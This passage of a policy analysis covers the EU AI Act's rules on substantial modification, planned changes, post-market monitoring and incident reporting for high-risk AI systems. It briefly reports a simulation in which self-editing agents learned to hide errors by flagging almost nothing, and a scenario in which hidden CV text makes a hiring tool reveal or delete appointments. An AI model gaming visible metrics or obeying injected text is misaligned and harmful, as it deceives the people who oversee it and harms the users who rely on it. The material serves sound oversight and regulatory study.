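The test would also reject many good releases. A version that fails in 0.05% of cases, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Some bad releases would still pass. If 52 releases in a row each had a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, each would have a 5% chance of passing, and there would be a 93% chance that at least one passed.

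These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Often they aren't independent. Kaplan asked each of his questions in six wordings, and similarities among the answers increased the variance of his comparisons up to threefold. With a threefold increase, 3,000 passes provide about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones, and the company can claim only that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

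A method that needs fewer test cases is to give the old and new versions the same inputs and compare the cases where their results differ. Suppose the old version reads an applicant's work history correctly in 90% of CVs and the new one in 88%. With separate samples, the company would need about 3,800 CVs for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. In a paired test, most CVs show no difference because both versions get them right or both get them wrong. If the new version fails on 3% of CVs that the old one read correctly and succeeds on 1% that the old one got wrong, about 800 CVs are enough for the same chance of detection.

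For very rare failures, pairing barely reduces the number of trials needed. If the company runs 300 inputs through both versions and sees no difference, it can conclude only that the versions differ on fewer than 1% of inputs, by the same 3/n rule. To support a claim of "below 0.1%", it still needs about 3,000 inputs. Pairing can reduce the checking, though. If the two versions give different results for 4% of the inputs, a person has to look at 120 cases a week instead of 3,000.

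*RADE* (2026) defines a simple measure for this purpose, the probability that two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome for the same request, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a human. The measure shows where to look, but not whether a change is good or bad. It also misses changes in what an answer says if the type of outcome stays the same. In the credit example, an assistant that approved the same loans but began giving religion as the reason would score zero.

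*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers keep a new version of a rented model out of their product until it passes a comparison of this kind. They can do this only if the supplier lets them stay on the old version in the meantime.

Small tests can also miss large changes. The smallest shift in refusal rate that Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points. His 30 questions about resources, each asked in six wordings, could detect a shift of about 3 points with reasoning on, but only shifts of at least 6.5 to 11 points in the harder cases. Most of the uncertainty came from the models' own randomness, so he recommends spending money on more questions before a better judge. He calculates that a company would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version to tell a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

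Paired tests also miss problems that the chosen inputs do not trigger, and a company that reuses the same inputs every week will gradually tune its product to them. *RADE* therefore recommends adding new inputs that differ from the old ones.

Tests that compare each release only with the one before it also miss slow decline. If each of 12 monthly updates lowers the hiring tool's accuracy by half a point, a test that can detect a two-point drop will probably pass every update, and after a year the tool will be six points worse. The company can catch this by also comparing each release with version 1.0, the one it assessed.

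## Which changes require a new assessment of a high-risk system

The provider of a high-risk system has to assess it again after a "substantial modification", as defined in Article 3(23). The provider can release any other change, such as a bug fix or a new logo, under the old assessment. Whether old test results still hold after a change is a difficult technical question, but the legal duty to reassess depends on that definition.

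### The definition

According to the wording quoted in *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of this Regulation*, on the Springlex site, a substantial modification has four elements:

1. Somebody changes an AI system.
2. The change comes after the system has gone on the market or into service.
3. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
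4. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment only if someone changes it. A hiring tool that gets worse only because applicants switch to two-column CVs therefore does not need one.

The word "affects" is harder to interpret. A workable meaning is that a change affects compliance when the old evidence no longer shows that the system complies. The word can hardly mean only that the system stops complying, because a provider may not sell such a system anyway and a new assessment would only confirm the failure. It also can't sensibly cover every change in a test result, because nearly every update to a language model would then count.

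*Recital 128* in the European Commission's online text supports this reading, since it covers any change that "may affect" compliance. Its examples, a new operating system and a new software architecture, are odd choices for AI. The hiring tool might rank applicants identically on a new operating system, while one extra sentence in its prompt could reorder every shortlist. Although a provider could object that a recital cannot widen an article, if only actual effects counted, the software company would have to run much of a new assessment to find out whether it needed one.

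The definition also doesn't require the effect to be harmful. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the information systems professor Daniel Schnurr, describes it as "direction-neutral", since a change can even take a system out of the high-risk class. Suppose the software company improves its disability filter, and the share of CV pairs in which mentioning a disability changes the shortlist falls from 1.5% to 0.5%. This improvement affects compliance, so the definition, read literally, could require a new assessment even though the tool has become fairer.

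### The older test for ordinary products

The legislators took the concept from existing product law, which the Commission explains in a 2022 notice known as the Blue Guide. As CERRE summarises it, a modified product counts as new if three conditions are all met:

- its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee
- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased
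- somebody then makes the product available or, where the law covers this, puts it into service

The Blue Guide has a parallel test for software. Updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

Article 3(23) does not include the Blue Guide's condition about hazard and risk. Under the Blue Guide, the better disability filter would not make the tool a new product, because it adds no hazard and lowers the risk. Since Recital 128 describes the AI Act's concept of substantial modification as "in line with" the established one, there is a good argument for treating changes that only improve safety the same way under the Act.

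The provider still has to show that the change improves the system without making it worse in any respect. For example, an update could raise the hiring tool's overall accuracy while lowering older applicants' chances. The Blue Guide isn't binding either, but the EU's new machinery regulation will make a similar definition law from January 2027.

### The new assessment

Article 43(4), as published online by the European Commission, requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system, even if its current deployer keeps using it and nobody sells it again. The main exception is for changes that the provider determined in advance.

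According to the Blue Guide, a manufacturer doing a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests or write new documentation for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. If the software company changes only the format of the hiring tool's logs, it can rewrite the documentation's section on logging and keep its bias results. But it can keep very few of those results if it replaces the language model.

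A provider can save work by reassessing only the aspects of a system that a change affected, but it has to know which aspects those are. With a fine-tuned model, it often doesn't. For example, a provider that retrains a model to improve accuracy and skips the bias tests doesn't know whether the retraining also changed the model's bias.

*Annex 7* on the European Commission's site requires providers that use a notified body to tell it about relevant changes they intend to make and any they discover have already happened. For example, the supplier of a rented model might alter it without notice. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. It must assess and approve the change before issuing a supplement.

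The software company assesses its own tool, so no outside body checks its decision about whether a change is substantial. It also has to pay for a new assessment if it decides that the change is. Its quality management system must include a procedure for handling modifications, so a careful company would record, for every release, why it did or did not consider the change substantial. Without that record, an authority investigating years later would find it hard to reconstruct the decision.

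### When a customer makes the change

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, including a customer, becomes its provider. If the supermarket chain substantially modifies its own copy of the hiring tool, it must carry out a conformity assessment. The software company remains the provider for all its other customers. It must also help the chain with the assessment, because the exemption from this duty for companies that rule out high-risk use is unlikely to apply to a tool that is already high-risk.

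CERRE finds no direct duty on the customer to tell the original provider about the modification. The software company might therefore keep sending weekly updates to a copy it is no longer responsible for, and any of these updates could invalidate the supermarket chain's new assessment.

The same article covers anyone who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, for instance by building a CV-ranking tool on a licensed chat system. CERRE describes some cases that are much less clear:

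- A company gives all its employees a general AI assistant. Recruiters still rank applicants by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees.
- University teachers use an assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the students' answers themselves.
- An AI agent with access to a company's internal systems begins to do high-risk work as part of a broader task, though nobody chose to use it for that.

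These cases have no first assessment to compare the new use with. A strict interpretation would turn a great many employers and universities into providers of high-risk systems. A lenient one would let a recruiter use a product that nobody has assessed for hiring to get something very close to a ranking, such as a table comparing 20 applicants on three criteria. CERRE suggests that the answer should depend on how much the assistant contributes to the decision. That is sensible, but an employer would find this contribution hard to measure.

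### Five changes to a hiring tool

CERRE also discusses an example similar to the software company's tool. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and the retailer or the vendor then changes it in one of five ways. CERRE considers the promotion case likely to be a substantial modification and leaves the other four open. The table's answers for those four are inferences from the definition and the Blue Guide.

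| Change | Made by | Substantial? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking employees for promotion, using their performance and attendance data, with video analysis of candidates added | retailer | very likely | a different high-risk use, new data and a new function |
| Ranking applicants for every type of job | retailer | unclear | the same listed use, but applicants the vendor may not have tested for |
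| Retraining on the latest 12 months of applications | retailer | depends on the results | the same kind of data, but results may shift between groups |
| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | retailer | depends on what the vendor tested | no new code, but a different shortlist |
| Replacing the underlying language model | vendor | probably, unless planned | most of the test results came from the old model |

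The promotion case would probably be a substantial modification even without the video feature, because Annex III lists promotion decisions separately from recruitment. If the video feature inferred candidates' emotions, the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work could also apply.

Whether using the tool for additional job types requires a new assessment depends on who extends the use. Version 1.0 of the software company's tool is meant for shop-floor jobs, and the company warns in the instructions that nobody has tested it for managers. If the company starts to advertise it for management jobs, it changes the intended purpose. If the supermarket chain uploads managers' CVs, the answer is less obvious, because the chain hasn't altered the system and the provider defines the intended purpose. One could argue that the chain has only broken the instructions. On this argument, nobody would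 have to assess the tool for managers, even though an applicant for a manager's job gets the same untested ranking in either case.

The company could avoid the problem by declaring a broader purpose from the start, such as ranking applicants for all retail jobs, but it would then have to test the tool for all of them. CERRE calls this a strategic choice because it determines how the burden of later assessments is split between the vendor and its customers.

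A retrained system can pass or fail its test by chance. The software company's tool passed its disability test with 15 failures in 1,000 CV pairs, against a limit of 20. If its true failure rate is 1.5%, an unchanged tool would exceed the limit in about 8% of repeat tests on fresh pairs. A provider therefore needs to decide before retraining how large a shift it will treat as real, because otherwise it can dismiss bad results as noise.

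A customer can change the tool's performance considerably just by changing the cut-off. The tool normally shortlists five of 20 applicants. If a customer extends the list to eight and six of them are suitable, the share of suitable people on the shortlist falls from 83% to 75%, below the company's threshold of 80%. But the tool then leaves out only 25% of suitable applicants instead of 48%, which many of them would consider an improvement. If the company tested lists of eight and described the result in its file, it foresaw the change. If it only included the setting in the menu, it foresaw that customers might use it but not what the effect would be, and it is unclear from the definition whether that is enough.

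Of the four open cases, the argument for a new assessment is strongest when the vendor replaces the model. The technical file names the exact model version, and after the switch the old test results on accuracy, bias and hidden instructions describe a product the vendor no longer sells. The vendor could argue that the new model is better and that better software counts as maintenance, but to prove the improvement it would have to repeat most of the tests, and so do much of the new assessment.

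### CERRE's proposed criteria

To make such cases more predictable, CERRE proposes that official guidance treat compliance as affected when a change:

- adds functions that create new or greater risks
- significantly alters how well the system does its job
- significantly alters other required qualities, such as bias, robustness or interpretability

It would add examples of changes that do and do not require a new assessment, and list where changes occur: the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and the organisation that uses the system.

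The catalogue would stop companies from looking only at the model, since a new prompt or a weaker filter can matter as much as retraining. However, the catalogue also includes organisational changes that may fall outside the definition. If the supermarket chain halves the number of recruiters who check the shortlists, human oversight gets worse, but nobody has changed the AI system. The criteria also don't specify what "significantly" means, which is the hardest part. An engineer needs a number, or at least an example, to apply it.

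CERRE wants routine updates to generally fall outside the rule, so that providers do not delay improvements for fear of a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and other CERRE members supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and they might benefit from a narrow definition. CERRE states that the research was independent. Its concern about delayed improvements is reasonable in any case, because faults go uncorrected when providers are afraid to update a system.

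### Four linked hospital systems

A change to one system can also make another one worse. CERRE describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors around surgery:

- **System A** estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before the operation.
- **System B** suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- **System C** watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they get worse. It uses tighter alarm limits for A's high-risk patients and looser ones for the rest, so that nurses don't face constant false alarms.
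- **System D** helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's output.

The vendor of system A recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor planned this update in advance, so the update probably needs no new assessment. But a high-risk rating from A now means something different, and the vendor of system C set C's alarm limits for the old ratings.

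Patients could be harmed even though A has become more accurate and nobody has changed C. Suppose that, out of 1,000 elderly patients, the old version of A rated 300 as high-risk and the new one rates 200. The 100 patients who lose the rating now get C's looser limits. Suppose also that five of them deteriorate, and that C gives timely warning in 90% of such cases with tight limits and 70% with loose ones. On average, staff would then notice the deterioration too late in one more of these five patients.

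The definition does not cover this harm because A's vendor foresaw its change and C has not changed. The hospital connected the systems, but it may know little about how their vendors tested them. CERRE does not settle who should be responsible. C's vendor could state in its instructions which version of A it tested with, and the hospital could check with C's vendor before accepting an update to A. This would work in a hospital with four systems, but less well where dozens of systems exchange data.

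### Many small changes

A slow decline in accuracy is a legal problem as well as a testing one. If the hiring tool loses half a percentage point of accuracy with each monthly update, the seventh update takes it below its 80% threshold, even though that update lowered accuracy by the same amount as the others.

A company that compares each version only with the previous one can honestly record seven insignificant changes, even if their combined effect is significant. Article 3(23) gives some support for comparing each version with the one originally assessed, because it refers to the initial conformity assessment. But it also uses the singular "a change", so a company could argue that the legislators meant each update to be judged separately.

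The intended purpose can also change gradually. A tool built to rank applicants for shop assistant jobs might later be used for warehouse staff, then shift supervisors and finally store managers. Each step seems small, but applicants for store manager jobs have little in common with the applicants in the original tests.

CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though it warns about the extra burden. The check would matter most for self-assessed systems, because they have no certificate whose expiry would require a new review. The burden could be light if the company has kept its original tests and can rerun them on the current version.

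### When a changed system is still the same system

Philosophers have long asked whether a ship remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every plank. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act depends on a similar judgement, because a substantial modification turns a system into a legally new one. He proposes that an AI system remains the same over time if three things stay the same:

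- its function, such as sorting patients by urgency
- its "trustworthiness profile", meaning the commitments it has to meet, for instance on accuracy, fairness and explanations
- its "trustworthiness level", an overall measure of how well it meets them

His main example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the vendor retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints to protect older patients, and adds explanations of what would have changed a patient's result. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the vendor insists the system is the same. Clinicians disagree, because the explanations have become useless and some clinicians no longer trust the system.

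Under Ferrario's test, the clinicians are probably right. The fairness constraints and the explanations changed the profile, so unless the vendor had planned for them, the hospital has a new system. Stable accuracy is not enough to show that a system is the same, because the system can become worse at something else it was supposed to do.

As a legal test, however, the proposal would be too strict, because it requires equal trustworthiness levels and even two measurements of an unchanged system rarely agree exactly. A regulator would have to decide how much difference to tolerate, which is the same problem as deciding what "affects" means. A single overall level can also hide a trade-off, such as better accuracy but more bias, whereas the Act's requirements apply separately. Ferrario presents his framework as a way to make such judgements explicit, not as a tested compliance procedure.

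Ferrario also asks when two copies in use at the same time count as the same system. The vendor in his example had licensed its system to 12 institutions, and at least one of them had changed its copy. He argues that the Act has no test of its own for deciding this for stand-alone systems. The software company could easily face the same question. If 40 customers each choose their own scoring weights, up to 40 configurations operate under one declaration, and a bias found at one supermarket may or may not exist at the others. He recommends that providers describe the intended purpose precisely enough to test it, and that they report trustworthiness in a standard form. Both would also make it easier to judge whether a change is substantial.

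### Choosing a change that avoids the label

Some companies may design their changes to stay outside the definition. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies what legal scholars call "avoision", conduct that saves money by complying with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The paper cites estimates that compliance with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models. In one of its historical examples, seed producers avoided the EU's rules on genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.

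A provider of a hiring tool could try something similar in several ways:

- It could spread one large change over 12 monthly updates.
- It could turn the change into a setting, so that customers make it and risk becoming providers themselves.
- It could let the supplier of the language model make the change under the same model name, and call the result maintenance.
- It could describe the intended purpose so broadly that hardly any later use falls outside it.

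On paper, the definition is fairly robust against these tactics because it depends on the effect of a change, not the technique. A new prompt that makes rankings less fair counts as much as retraining with the same result. A vague purpose also creates more work for the provider, which must show that the system works for everything the purpose covers. In practice, an effect counts only if someone measures it, and for most high-risk systems the company responsible for measuring it has a reason not to.

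This is still a prediction. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act, and the duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply.

### Systems sold before the rules start

Article 111 creates the clearest incentive to avoid changes, because it exempts older high-risk systems until their design changes significantly. Under recital 39 of the 2026 amendment, if one copy of the hiring tool were lawfully sold on 1 December 2027, the exemption would also cover every later copy of the same type and model.

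Recital 177 of the Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification by comparison with the initial conformity assessment, but systems that predate the high-risk rules never had one. No change to them can have been "foreseen or planned" in that assessment, and there may be no test results to show whether a change has reduced compliance. The recital also covers changes of intended purpose, while Article 111(2) mentions only changes in design. If a customer starts using an old hiring tool for promotions without altering it, that could be a significant change under the recital but not under the article.

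The legislators had good reason to include the exemption, because without it every employer with an older tool might have had to stop using it on the same day, and vendors would all have needed assessments at once. But the exemption also discourages vendors from redesigning flawed tools. Suppose the company discovers in 2029 that its exempt tool treats applicants with career gaps unfairly, and that the best remedy is a redesigned scoring method. Redesigning the tool would end the exemption, so the company has a reason to leave it as it is, even though discrimination law and unhappy customers may push it to act.

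For tools built on models rented from a supplier, the exemption may not last long. Suppliers retire old model versions, and the software company then has to move its tool to a new one. If the new model significantly changes how the tool ranks people, the exemption probably ends, even though the supplier forced the switch. Companies that run a model on their own computers can leave it unchanged and keep the exemption much longer, so older products that rarely change may escape assessment the longest.

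### The Cyber Resilience Act and the missing guidelines

The EU has already had to answer a similar question for software security. The definition of substantial modification in the Cyber Resilience Act, its law on the security of digital products, closely resembles the one in the AI Act. It also covers changes after sale that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. As CERRE reports, the Commission's draft guidance on that law separates routine updates from substantial ones by considering whether an update brings new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Relevant factors include:

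- whether the update opens a new route for attackers
- whether it makes new kinds of attack possible
- whether it changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk

Suppose the software company gives its hiring tool access to recruiters' calendars so that it can arrange interviews. Hidden text in a CV might then make the tool reveal or delete appointments, which was impossible before, so the update may well be substantial. A patch that only blocks hidden text reduces a known risk and would normally be routine. An engineer could reach both conclusions from descriptions of the two updates, without running any tests.

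That method would also help with the AI Act, especially for new tools and functions. It would help less with bias, because retraining can change who gets shortlisted without adding a function or a new way for things to go wrong. The two laws can also treat the same update differently. A retrained model might be a substantial modification under the AI Act but irrelevant to cybersecurity, so a company subject to both laws has to check each update under both.

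The Commission must also issue guidelines on substantial modification under the AI Act. *Article 96* on the European Commission's site sets no deadline for them, although it sets one of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on the overlap with product law. The Commission planned them for 2026, according to its list of upcoming guidance reproduced in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In June 2026 they were still in preparation, according to CERRE, and there was no sign of them by early December.

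The delay matters even though no provider has to reassess a high-risk system yet. A company that wants to sell a new hiring tool after 2 December 2027 has to decide during its first assessment how broadly to describe the tool's purpose, which settings to test and which later changes to plan for. If the guidelines appear only after that assessment, the company may learn that an ordinary update counts as substantial because of something it left out of its first technical file.

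## Changes planned in advance and monitoring after sale

A provider can avoid many reassessments by planning later changes during the first assessment. The software company could state in its technical file that it will retrain the hiring tool every quarter, and describe how it will test each new version and which results would stop a release. If the plan is good enough, each retrained version can go to customers under the original assessment. The company must then monitor how the tool performs in use, because it could only predict how later versions would behave when it wrote the plan.

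### The exemption for systems that keep learning

Article 43(4), in the European Commission's online text, exempts a change from reassessment under three conditions:

- the system continues to learn after it has gone on the market or into service
- the provider determined the change and its effect on performance at the time of the first conformity assessment
- the technical file describes the change

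Point 2(f) of *Annex IV*, on the European Commission's site, requires the provider to describe the planned changes in detail, together with the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. A sentence such as "we will retrain the tool from time to time" is therefore not enough. Under point 2(g), the provider must also include signed and dated test reports that cover the planned changes too.

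A provider can produce the required test reports before making a change by trying the change on existing data. The software company could train a version of the tool on applications from 2025, apply its retraining procedure to those from 2026, and run its usual tests on the result. The tests would show how well the procedure worked on one year's data, which is some evidence of how well it will work on the next year's.

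### Drift within limits

Suppose the hiring tool adjusts its scoring every night based on which applicants recruiters invited that day. The company has set limits on how much the tool's test results may change, but nobody can predict whose scores will rise. It is unclear whether the company has "pre-determined" such a change.

On a narrow reading, the exemption covers only changes the provider can describe in detail in advance. Almost no learning system could use it, since a developer who knew what the system would learn could program that in directly. On a wider reading, the provider needs to fix only the learning procedure and the limits. CERRE supports this reading and considers learning from user feedback exempt if the provider anticipated and assessed the effects on performance, and if those effects stay within the limits of the risk assessment.

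The wider reading is more convincing, but it makes the choice of limits very important. A cap on how far each scoring weight may move does not limit the effect on people, because a tiny adjustment can reverse the ranking of two candidates with close scores. Limits on test results are better, but they cover only what the company tests. If it never measures how older applicants fare, their chances could fall for months while every recorded figure stays within its limits.

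Setting bounds on drift is even harder for AI agents, because they adjust their own plans as they work. As of early 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no guidance from the AI Office on behaviour that changes while a system runs. The draft risk management standard does at least require providers to consider how adaptive a system is when they identify its risks.

### Updates made by hand

Most providers don't let a product learn on its own. Instead, their developers prepare, test and release new versions. Recital 128 describes learning systems as "automatically adapting" how they carry out their functions, so the exemption in Article 43(4) probably does not cover a quarterly release that engineers make by hand.

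The provider can still rely on Article 3(23), under which a change is substantial only if the provider had not "foreseen or planned" it in the first assessment. An authority could object that this would make Article 43(4) superfluous, since every planned change would already be exempt, but the authority's reading would leave the words "foreseen or planned" with almost no effect of their own. Annex IV also requires a description of planned changes "where applicable", without restricting this to learning systems, and CERRE treats Articles 3(23) and 43(4) as separate routes when it discusses replacing the underlying language model.

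The authority's reading would also be perverse, because it could exempt a tool that updates itself from reassessment but not a tool whose changes an engineer checks first. Providers that update by hand thus have a good argument against that reading, but a cautious provider would still document and test its planned changes as thoroughly as Article 43(4) requires.

Predicting a change is probably not enough. The software company can foresee that its supplier will one day retire the language model, but it cannot test a successor that nobody has built. For a tool built on a rented model, replacing that model is therefore both the most important change and the hardest to plan. The company could rehearse the switch with two existing models to see whether its tests detect a bad replacement. That would be weaker evidence than a rehearsal of retraining, because the next model may differ from the current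 one in ways the previous one did not.

### The American change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has described in more detail what a plan should contain. Congress gave it the power to approve "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and later changes that follow the authorised plan need no new application.

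The FDA expects three parts:

1. **The changes.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test and that keep the device within its intended use. It states whether the device will adapt automatically or whether staff will make the change, and whether every copy or only some will receive it.
2. **The method.** For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed criteria and deliver the update to users.
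3. **The effect on risk.** The manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, sets out the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes could affect each other.

The FDA covers both manual and automatic changes, so American manufacturers do not face the uncertainty about manual updates. Congress also required that a device be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot use a plan to sell an unfinished product.

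The software company could use the same structure for its hiring tool. The figures are again illustrative.

| Part of the plan | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| The change | Every quarter, we retrain the scoring step on CVs from the past 12 months. The language model, prompts, disability filter and intended purpose stay the same. |
| The method | Two recruiters rate the applicants without knowing whom the employer hired. We repeat all five tests from the first assessment on fresh CVs. We release the new version only if it passes every threshold and its accuracy is at most two points below that of version 1.0. Otherwise we keep the current version. |
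| The effect on risk | The tool keeps up with new job titles and CV formats. It could also learn the recruiters' prejudices, which the tests for women and for applicants with disabilities may reveal. |

The comparison with version 1.0 guards against slow decline. Retraining for management jobs, or with a new language model, would fall outside the plan.

Before a medical device goes on sale, an FDA reviewer reads the plan for changing it later and can reject the plan or ask for tighter limits. The company that makes the hiring tool assesses the tool itself, so nobody outside the company has to read its plan. The EU therefore gives self-assessed products much the same flexibility as American medical devices get, but without the review that makes the American plans credible.

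### Medical devices under both EU laws

The EU's rules for AI in medical devices are closer to the American arrangement. When device law requires a notified body to assess a device, that body examines the technical file, including any plan for later changes. In June 2025, the AI Board and the group of national medical device authorities issued joint guidance that treats the AI Act and device law as applying together, so a manufacturer has to check an update under both.

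CERRE points to more detailed guidance on software changes under device law, which includes examples of significant and non-significant changes and a decision flowchart. It was written for devices still sold under certificates from before the current device law, so it is closer to the AI Act's exemption for older systems than to planned changes. Its method could still help, since an engineer can follow a flowchart without a lawyer.

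The 2026 amendment kept medical devices under the AI Act. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people well enough to justify limiting particular AI requirements. It may limit the duty to keep a technical file, but not the requirements of Article 43 or the monitoring duty in Article 72. A manufacturer might therefore be able to shorten its paperwork, but it would still need an assessed plan to use the exemption for changes planned in advance.

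### A credit agent that rewrites itself

Changes are hardest to plan when AI agents improve their own instructions. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) proposes a way to keep such changes reviewable. Its example is a lender's team of agents, one of which checks alerts about possible business customers and their owners. The agents have to adapt when a regulator reinterprets the rules.

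The language model stays frozen. The agents may change only the "harness", meaning their written instructions, how they call tools, and which named components they use and how these are arranged. The ownership check is one such component. One procedure tries small edits, such as raising an ownership threshold from 25% to 40%. If this procedure fails three times in a row on the same kind of error, a second procedure may replace the whole component with another from a fixed library.

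Every proposed change must then pass the same test on past cases:

- It must reduce the type of error that prompted it, by more than chance would explain.
- It may turn at most 0.5% of the current version's correct answers into wrong ones.

The system records the decision in a tamper-evident log before it puts a change into use. An inspector can later see what changed, why, and which test the change passed. Retraining a model doesn't give an inspector a comparable record, because nobody can tell the purpose of a change from millions of altered numbers.

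Akhtyamov simulated this procedure in 90 runs of 23,000 alerts each. In one scenario, the rule changed so that critical news reports alone no longer justified flagging a customer. The table shows the average results of ten runs after the change.

| Procedure | Harmless cases flagged | Cases that should have been flagged but were not |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 36.9% | 1.8% |
| Changes admitted by the full test | 2.0% | 1.8% |
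| Changes admitted if they reduced visible errors | 2.0% | 79.7% |

The weaker test failed because the lender's staff reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the others, so they saw all the false alarms but few of the missed cases. The agents learned to reduce visible errors by flagging almost nothing. Across all 90 runs, the weaker test accepted 550 changes, of which 309 made the results worse. The full test accepted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of those 144 increased errors on a second set of past cases.

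That clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, as Akhtyamov acknowledges, because the second set came from the same period and its labels came from the same rule. The simulation also used no language model. A simple program with 2% random errors stood in for the agent, another proposed changes at random from a fixed list, and the library already contained the right component. The experiment shows that the test works well for choosing among prepared options, but free text written by a language model could go wrong in many more ways. The data contained no information on sex, age or ethnic origin, so the test did not check for discrimination.

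The test also rejected some good changes. In the hardest scenario, it rejected the right replacement 24 times, and only five of ten runs recovered. All ten recovered when the limit on new errors was 1% instead of 0.5%. Either limit could let errors build up, because the test compares each proposal with the version in use at the time. If 12 successive changes each turned 0.5% of the correct answers into errors, up to 5.8% of the originally correct answers could be wrong, unless the improvements made up for them.

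Akhtyamov argues that a provider could meet Article 43(4) by putting the permitted edits, the library and the test into its technical file. That is plausible for the procedure, but the test also needs correct answers to compare with, which depend on the new rule. When he kept the old answers, the test rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the right one 470 times. Somebody has to write the new rule into the system after the first assessment, and the agents would learn any mistake in it. Even if a provider plans how its system will adapt to new law, it can't assess in advance whether its staff will interpret that law correctly.

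The plan would not cover changes to a rented model either. If the supplier alters the model, the agents can behave differently even if the harness is unchanged and the log is perfect.

### The duty to monitor

Only monitoring can show whether a plan works once people use the product. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The data must allow them to judge whether the system still complies. Where relevant, they must also examine how it interacts with other AI systems, which could help with the four linked hospital systems.

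*Recital 155*, on the European Commission's site, describes monitoring as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. The provider puts its monitoring plan in the technical file, along with its plan for changes. For the hiring tool, both plans should use the same measurements. If the company promises that the tool's accuracy will never fall below 80%, it needs a way to measure accuracy at its customers' offices.

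The Commission was originally supposed to set a binding template for monitoring plans. Under the amendment, it will instead issue guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems begin. Companies can adapt a voluntary template to their product, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans written in different ways.

Deployers hold much of the evidence. Article 26 requires the supermarket chain to monitor the tool according to the instructions and to inform the software company where relevant. If the chain has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the software company and the authority and stop using the tool. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Half of the year's logs could therefore be gone by the time of an annual bias review, so the software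 company should ask its customers to keep them longer.

### Serious incidents and corrections

Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, according to *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They normally have at most 15 days after learning of the incident, but only ten days for a death and two for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, according to *Article 73* on the European Commission's site. Providers whose systems the AI Office supervises report to that office instead.

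A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's reporting duties, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The supermarket chain could therefore have to report on a tool without knowing how the tool works.

For medical devices, reports under the AI Act cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries. This avoids duplicate reports but can split the evidence on one faulty update between two sets of files.

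The provider must investigate the incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This is demanding for a product with weekly releases, because the company has to preserve the version that caused the harm, which it may be unable to do if the model runs on a supplier's computers.

If a provider has reason to believe that its system does not comply, Article 20 also requires it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system immediately, as appropriate. A correction that substantially changes the system needs a new assessment before release, so the quickest safe response will often be to return to an earlier version that passed. A good change plan therefore includes a way to restore an earlier version, and a supply contract that keeps the old model available.

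Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment postponed only parts of the chapter on high-risk systems. But the postponed parts include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so the two duties appear to have no practical effect yet. Older tools that keep their exemption are exempt from both duties for longer, so their providers need not look for the faults that would justify a redesign. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for serious incidents on 26 September 2025, almost two months after its deadline for the final guidance.

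### Harms that monitoring finds late or never

Some failures are too rare to be noticed before the next retrained version is released. If the hiring tool confuses two applicants' records once in 10,000 applications, the supermarket chain's 40,000 applications a year will produce about four such cases. There is a 37% chance that none occurs in a given quarter. If recruiters notice only one confusion in ten, the company will hear of one about every two and a half years, and it may release ten retrained versions in that time.

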